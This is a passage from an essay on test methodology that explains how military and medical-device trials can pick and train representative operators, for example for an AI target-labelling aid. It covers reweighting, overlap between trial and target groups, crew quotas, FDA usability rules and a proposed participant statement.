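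Radiologists' skill without the aid did not reliably predict their gain from it either, but Yu and colleagues show how easily analysts could conclude that it did. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks unskilled and then seems to improve with AI, even if the AI does nothing. When the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, they found a strong but spurious relationship, which disappeared when they used separate cases. Testers who sort crews by skill should therefore measure skill and the aid's effect on separate runs.

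Large samples don't guarantee that reweighting will work. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines 111 randomised trials of letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, adjusting for measured differences between households. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, a large error when press reports put the savings at around 2%. The first utilities to adopt the letters tended to serve more environmentalist areas, and they started with heavy energy users, who had more to save. An army that gives a prototype to its most enthusiastic division first could similarly overestimate how well it will work in other divisions, even with thousands of soldiers in the trial.

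### Groups that nobody tested

Reweighting multiplies each group's influence by its share of the fielded operators divided by its share of the trial participants, which means dividing by zero if the group was absent from the trial. Every kind of person in the target population must therefore have some chance of taking part, a requirement that Degtiar and Rose call "positivity" and others call "overlap". Huang (2024) points out in *Overlap Violations in External Validity* that neither later adjustment nor more data on people's traits can repair a failure of overlap.

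When a trial leaves out a group of operators, the remaining bias equals that group's share of the force multiplied by the difference between its average on the measured outcome and the average of the tested groups.

Suppose no new operators take part in the first invented example. Experts and typical operators, in their fielded proportions, catch 72.9% of errors, and new operators would have caught 50%. The bias is 0.3 × 22.9, or 6.9 points. But the testers don't know the 50%, only that new operators catch between none and all of the errors, so the force's catch rate could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. Huang notes that ranges calculated without assumptions tend to be extremely wide, and they widen as the missing share grows.

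Assumptions narrow the range. If the testers are confident that new operators catch at least 40% of errors but no more than typical operators do, the force's rate is between 63% and 72%. They could also estimate the new operators' rate by extending a straight line through the results of the two tested groups. In this example, that gives the correct figure of 50%, but only because the invented figures are evenly spaced. In the survey where reliance on AI rose and then fell with knowledge of it, a line through the two more knowledgeable groups would have predicted that the least knowledgeable people relied on AI more than the middle group, when they actually relied on it less.

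Huang applies a more formal version of this reasoning to a programme of cash grants for young people in northern Uganda. In the trial, the grants increased vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting to the region's population reduced the estimate to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68. The reweighted estimate still leaves out people who would never have applied for a grant or would have failed the screening, because everyone in the trial had applied and passed. The gain in earnings was more fragile. It could disappear if an untested group made up 18% of the population and membership in that group explained 18% of the variation in the grant's effect.

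*Transportability without positivity* (2023) discusses two common ways around the problem. Analysts can restrict their conclusion to the groups they tested, but that no longer answers the original question. Or they can ignore the trait that separates the tested groups from the rest, which is safe only if the trait makes little difference. The paper proposes instead combining the trial data with a simulation of the missing group, so the result depends on how well the simulation represents people nobody has observed. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) proposes ordinary reweighting for well-represented groups and a range of assumed values for the others.

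Allcott gives a surgical example of applying trial results to an untested group. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

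Testing even a few participants from the missing group can greatly reduce the uncertainty. If four crews of new operators completed ten runs each, with the same variation as before, the standard error of that group's mean would be about 6.2 points. Because the group is 30% of the force, this would add only about 1.9 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate, compared with a range 30 points wide if the group is not tested.

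## What can a trial do to make its results carry over?

Reweighting can't supply results for people nobody tested, so the most useful remedies are those applied before the first run. Testers can change how they pick and train crews and who stands next to them, and they can measure again later.

### Picking the crews

The simplest remedy is to list the units that will receive the system, draw several at random, and draw whole crews from their rosters. A whole crew brings its real mix of ability, its habits and its reluctant members. Testers don't have to know which of these traits affect the result, as analysts must when they reweight data from an unrepresentative sample.

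How a crew is chosen within its squadron matters as much as which squadron it comes from, because a trial that asks only ordinary units may still be sent their best crews. Suppose a commander has four crews whose long-run averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The best of four will, on average, be about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so always sending the best crew adds about 8 points to the result. Choosing the crew by lot adds no such bias. Commanders can't rank their crews perfectly, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would probably be in the same direction in every squadron.

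A random draw takes crews away from their duties, and a small draw can miss a group altogether. If crews of new operators make up 30% of the force, six random crews will include none of them about 12% of the time.

Quotas can ensure that a trial includes inexperienced and less able crews. In a trial with six crews, testers might use personnel records to reserve two places for crews with less than a year in the job and one for a crew with low aptitude scores. It is better to set quotas for whole crews, because filling them person by person may break up intact crews. A commander can still fill a novice place with the best novices, so testers should also draw lots within each quota. Quotas can't make the crews representative in motivation.

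If different people operate the new and old systems in a comparison, the two groups also need to be similar in ability. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) suggests assigning users to the two systems at random, or giving everyone a pretest and balancing the groups on their scores. Either method stops testers from assigning the better operators to the system they favour, even unconsciously. But both groups could still be much better than typical operators in the force.

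### Training them as the service will

Participants should take the course that the service plans to give its crews, in full and without extra coaching. The National Research Council warns that poorly trained operators can be as serious a problem in an operational test as hardware with a known defect. Extra training makes the results better than ordinary crews would achieve, and it also hides faults in the course.

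Those faults are common enough to be worth finding. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists several recommendations about training that came out of operational tests. One concerned the XM204, a munition that soldiers set out on the ground. The Army had to correct its training materials so that soldiers would understand the sensor's limits and avoid terrain that interferes with it. Testers who had briefed their soldiers on terrain beforehand might have missed the gap in the materials. The Board wants the services to use operational tests as an early check on training as well as on equipment.

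A drawback of this remedy is that the course must exist before the test. If the course is bad, a good machine may get a bad result, as arguably happened with Patriot. Adding a golden crew can help separate the machine's faults from the course's. The National Research Council accepts such crews as a way to find the upper limit of a system's performance, provided nobody presents their results as the performance to expect. If ordinary crews catch 66% of the machine's errors and the golden crew catches 90%, better selection and training together might raise the ordinary crews' rate by up to about 24 points. One golden crew gives only a rough figure, and it can't show how much of the gap a longer course would close.

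### Keeping developers out of the seat

US law already keeps most of a contractor's employees out of operational tests of major programmes. Testers could apply the same rule to any developmental run whose results may later be used as evidence about crews. Developers could still operate the system while debugging it, as long as testers leave those runs out of the figures for reliance, error and workload.

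Keeping developers out of the crew's seats is not enough if they can stand behind the crew and answer questions, as the programmers at MASH could. During measured runs, developers can watch from another room while testers log every occasion on which anyone helps the crew. This can delay the trial, because a fault that its author could fix in a minute may stop work for an afternoon. The rule also doesn't cover military personnel who have spent years on the project, and their ties to it are harder to spot than those of company employees.

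### Coming back later

A second round of measurements after several weeks would show whether operators are still learning, and a third, some months after fielding, would show whether they still check the machine's output. Each round should include some crews who have never taken part, because the original crews have also had practice at being tested.

Months of ordinary use produce far more machine errors than a trial. If 20 crews each see 100 labels a day, and the aid errs once in 500, they will see about 360 wrong labels in 90 days. But nobody in service knows which ones are wrong. To find them all, analysts would have to check 180,000 labels, and a random sample of 5,000 would contain only about ten errors. Follow-up after a trial therefore needs either a budget for checking labels or cases with known answers that testers insert into routine exercises.

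The Defense Science Board found that testing often ends with the operational tests, although people learn a great deal about a system's real performance afterwards. It recommended collecting system data and user feedback from training and operations in a repository open to developers and researchers. Some testing already continues after fielding. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the service's operational test agency tests upgrades and any alterations that materially change a fielded system's performance. Because these tests are triggered by changes to the equipment, a crew that has gradually stopped checking labels would not set off a new test if the software stayed the same.

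Measurements taken after fielding come too late to affect the first purchase, but they can still change training, tactics and the decision on the next batch.

### How medical-device testers choose users

Medical regulators face the same problem, because a company that designs an infusion pump understands it far better than the nurse who will use it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, first issued in 2016, is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the August 2026 revision left the core expectations unchanged, including tests with representative users from each distinct population. Research Collective, another consultancy, also calls the revision an update and not a rewrite.

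Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, two sets of users are distinct populations if they do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with it. For example, children and adults are separate populations, as are professionals and lay users. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each population, reflecting the range of people within it. To avoid bias, the manufacturer's employees should not take part unless all the real users are necessarily employees, such as specialised service staff. This exception closely resembles the one in US law on weapons contractors.

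The FDA's rules on training are stricter than anything in the Pentagon's instruction on operational tests. Participants receive roughly the training that real users will receive, or none if most users will get little or none. The FDA considers a test invalid if the training differs. Participants then wait before the test, because people forget what they learned. An hour may be enough, but one or more days may be better if forgetting is itself a risk. They can't think aloud during the test, since that doesn't reflect real use. If they make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes more training, it has to provide data showing that the training reduces the risk. Under such a rule, the Army could not have assumed that Patriot operators would compensate for the system's misclassifications.

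In the invented case of the labelling aid, new analysts, experienced analysts and the commanders who act on the labels would probably count as three populations, for a total of 45 people.

The number 15 comes from research on finding faults. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used one piece of software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the data and calculated the share of all known problems that the people in each sample had found.

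| Users in the sample | Problems found, average | Problems found, worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Testing more than 15 users reveals few additional problems, because only one user has to run into a problem for the trial to find it. If a menu confuses one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will confuse at least one of 15 users.

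Estimating how often people make an error is much harder. If 3 of the 15 make it, the observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 48%. Even if nobody makes it, the true rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The FDA describes the test as primarily qualitative, meant to show which part of the interface caused an error and why, not how often the error occurs. It also warns that the chance of encountering a problem varies considerably between users, and that problems are harder to find when the users are highly skilled.

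Fifteen users per group is a sensible number for finding faults in a military display, but it is too few to show that crews accept fewer than 5% of wrong labels. If the system needs a crew of three, the equivalent would be 15 crews per group, or 45 people.

### A staged programme

The National Academies point out that an operational test can have several aims, such as measuring typical performance, finding the most important flaws or measuring performance in the most demanding scenario. The most suitable participants differ from one aim to another, so a programme could change its participants as it goes along.

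In the first stage, experts look for faults while the software changes daily, and developers can sit beside them. A few new operators should also take part, since experts tend to work around a bad menu without mentioning it. This stage produces a list of faults, and nobody should calculate a rate from it.

The second stage estimates how much groups of operators differ. Testers might recruit ten experts, ten typical operators and ten newcomers, even though the force has few experts, and have each person work in a simulator with and without the machine. This could also serve as what the National Research Council calls a screening test, a small and fairly cheap preliminary test with operational realism, which helps planners estimate how much results vary and so how large the main test must be. If newcomers respond to the machine very differently from the others, the main test needs plenty of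 them. If the groups barely differ, and the sample was large enough to reveal a difference that matters, testers could reasonably use surrogates to check later versions of the machine.

For the third stage, the programme freezes the software. It chooses ordinary crews at random within quotas and trains them on the planned course. Their trial results provide the figures for the fielding decision.

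American programmes could fit these stages into documents they already have to produce. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) tells them to evaluate progress in increments for interim decisions, then determine effectiveness and suitability for the decision on fielding or full-rate production. It also tells them to evaluate user workload, user trust and training.

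An attractive number from the first stage could undermine the scheme if people are still quoting it in the third. The National Research Council observes that programme managers earn promotion by getting their programmes to the next milestone, which gives them a strong incentive to keep to the schedule and treat deficiencies as something to fix later. They also have little reason to prefer an average crew. The operational test agency should therefore choose the crews for the third stage, and anyone who quotes a figure should include a description of the people who produced it.

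### A minimum participant statement

Six entries would let a reader judge most of what matters about a trial's participants. The examples describe an invented third-stage trial of the labelling aid.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Three reconnaissance squadrons due to receive the aid next year |
| Selection | Two crews per squadron, chosen by lot; one crew replaced because of illness |
| Experience | Median of 3 years in the job, from 4 months to 14 years; two crews with under a year |
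| Hours of exposure | 40 hours of lessons and 25 of use before the first measured run; 55 of use by the last |
| Ties to the developer | No employees; one operator had attended a design workshop |
| Number of crews | 6 crews, 18 operators, 20 runs per crew |

The National Research Council uses the Army's operational test of the Longbow Apache attack helicopter to illustrate how a service justifies the size of a test. In the force-on-force phase, a team with the Longbow and a team with the older Apache each fought an opposing force. The Army wanted a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points in the probability of a hit, and accepted a 10% chance of seeing an improvement that wasn't there. That required about 325 opportunities to fire for each type of helicopter.

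This explanation fills in none of the six entries. The Council was describing a statistical method, and the Army may well have recorded all the details elsewhere. But two of the missing entries affect how much a reader can trust the calculation.

The formula doesn't account for the number of crews, because it treats every opportunity to fire as independent. If ten crews had shared the 325 opportunities on each helicopter, and results from the same crew had a correlation of 0.05, the 325 would be equivalent to only about 126 independent opportunities. The smallest improvement that the test could reliably detect would then rise from 10 points to about 16, or to about 20 with five crews.

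A trial can also report how much experience its operators had with each system. Pilots who had flown the older Apache for years would have had a head start on it, and the National Research Council admits that it is unclear what equal training on two systems means when operators already know one of them. Reporting the pilots' hours on each helicopter would show which one had the advantage, though it wouldn't settle what equal training means.

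A participant statement is hard to use without a matching description of the people who will operate the system. The description that DOT&E's 2017 guidebook asked for would still serve as a template, although the Pentagon cancelled the guidebook in December 2024, when it issued the manual on test plans and strategies. Where the number of crews or their experience is sensitive, the public version could give ranges. A participant statement takes up about a page and doesn't make the participants more representative, but it makes a golden crew harder to pass off as an ordinary one.

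### Has any remedy changed a result?

Direct evidence is scarce. Testers could make a convincing case by measuring the same system twice and changing only the choice of crews or only their training, but there seems to be no public military example of this.

The closest evidence concerns equipment reliability. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) discusses how systems' reliability differs between developmental and operational tests, with some problems first appearing in operational tests. More realistic conditions can therefore change a trial's verdict. But the operators are only one of many things that may change between the two kinds of test, and reliability is a measure of how often equipment fails, not how well people use it.

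Faulkner's figures show that adding users changes how many faults a test finds, but they cover only one civilian computer program. In the Idaho robot exercise, the choice of participants would have changed the estimated benefit of automation, but the groups were very small. The case for the remedies therefore rests mainly on measured differences between operators and on arithmetic. These are decent reasons to expect the remedies to work, but a programme can't use them to estimate how much accuracy it would get for its money.

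### "Ordinary units can't be spared"

This objection has some merit, especially against using many crews. Suppose a trial needs 120 runs and each crew can complete two a day. The runs take 60 crew-days whether six crews fly 20 each or 30 crews fly four each. But if every crew first needs a five-day course, the total rises to 90 crew-days with six crews and 210 with 30.

A trial can recruit from units that are about to receive the system, since they will have to take the course anyway. The first units in line may be unusually keen or well staffed, so it is safer to include some that will receive it later. Tests can also be combined with training, which the Pentagon named as a priority in the 1990s and the National Research Council supported. A squadron on an exercise is already away from its normal duties. But an instructor wants to stop a bad run and explain the mistake, while a tester needs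 the run to continue. They can agree in advance to leave a few runs uninterrupted.

Testers can also stop early. In a sequential test, they might analyse the first 40 events before deciding whether to hold another 40. According to the National Research Council, such tests need fewer events on average than a fixed design with the same confidence and power, although it is hard to schedule soldiers who may not be needed.

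When a unit really is unavailable, for instance because it is at war, testers have to use surrogates. It is then more honest to report a range for the missing group than a single figure.

### "The software changes too fast"

The Defense Science Board agrees with part of this complaint. It found that tests tied to acquisition milestones delayed software for weapons, and that no weapon programme was using the department's special route for software at the time. If software changes every fortnight, the results of a six-week crew trial would apply to a version three releases old.

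Medical regulators avoid repeating every test by asking what has changed for the user. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the algorithm but doesn't change the interface, the users or the training, its submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary, with no new user test. If the maker of an implanted pump replaces the physician's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new menus, the FDA expects a full report that includes a new user test. This distinction determines what a manufacturer submits, not how much human factors work it should do.

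The Pentagon could borrow the idea, but for AI aids it would need a stricter rule about when to bring crews back. Suppose an update stops the labelling aid from mistaking combine harvesters for artillery, but the aid now mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers. The screen looks the same, and the share of correct labels may even have gone up, but a crew that has learned to check farms will now check the wrong places. So testers should bring crews back when the pattern of the aid's errors changes, as well as when the interface does. For smaller updates, a few crews on call could run a short set of standard scenarios, as long as testers regularly replace some of them to keep the group from gradually becoming experts in the test.

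### "Tomorrow's operators will be specialists"

If a system will eventually have its own trade, with an entrance test and a six-month course, an average crew today may be a poor guide to how its operators will perform. A trial with today's crews would probably overstate errors, and the programme might then simplify or cancel a system that specialists could use very well.

If the service has approved the specialist posts and paid for the course, testers can select a pilot class by the new standard, train it, and treat it as the population of interest. If it hasn't, the people already in the units will get the controls, as with the Stinger.

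Even after a plan is approved, filling the posts with specialists takes years, and ordinary crews will operate the system until then. A programme can include both specialists and ordinary crews in the second stage and report their results separately. Analysts can then update the estimate for the whole force as specialists replace ordinary crews, without a new trial, unless the system or the course has changed.
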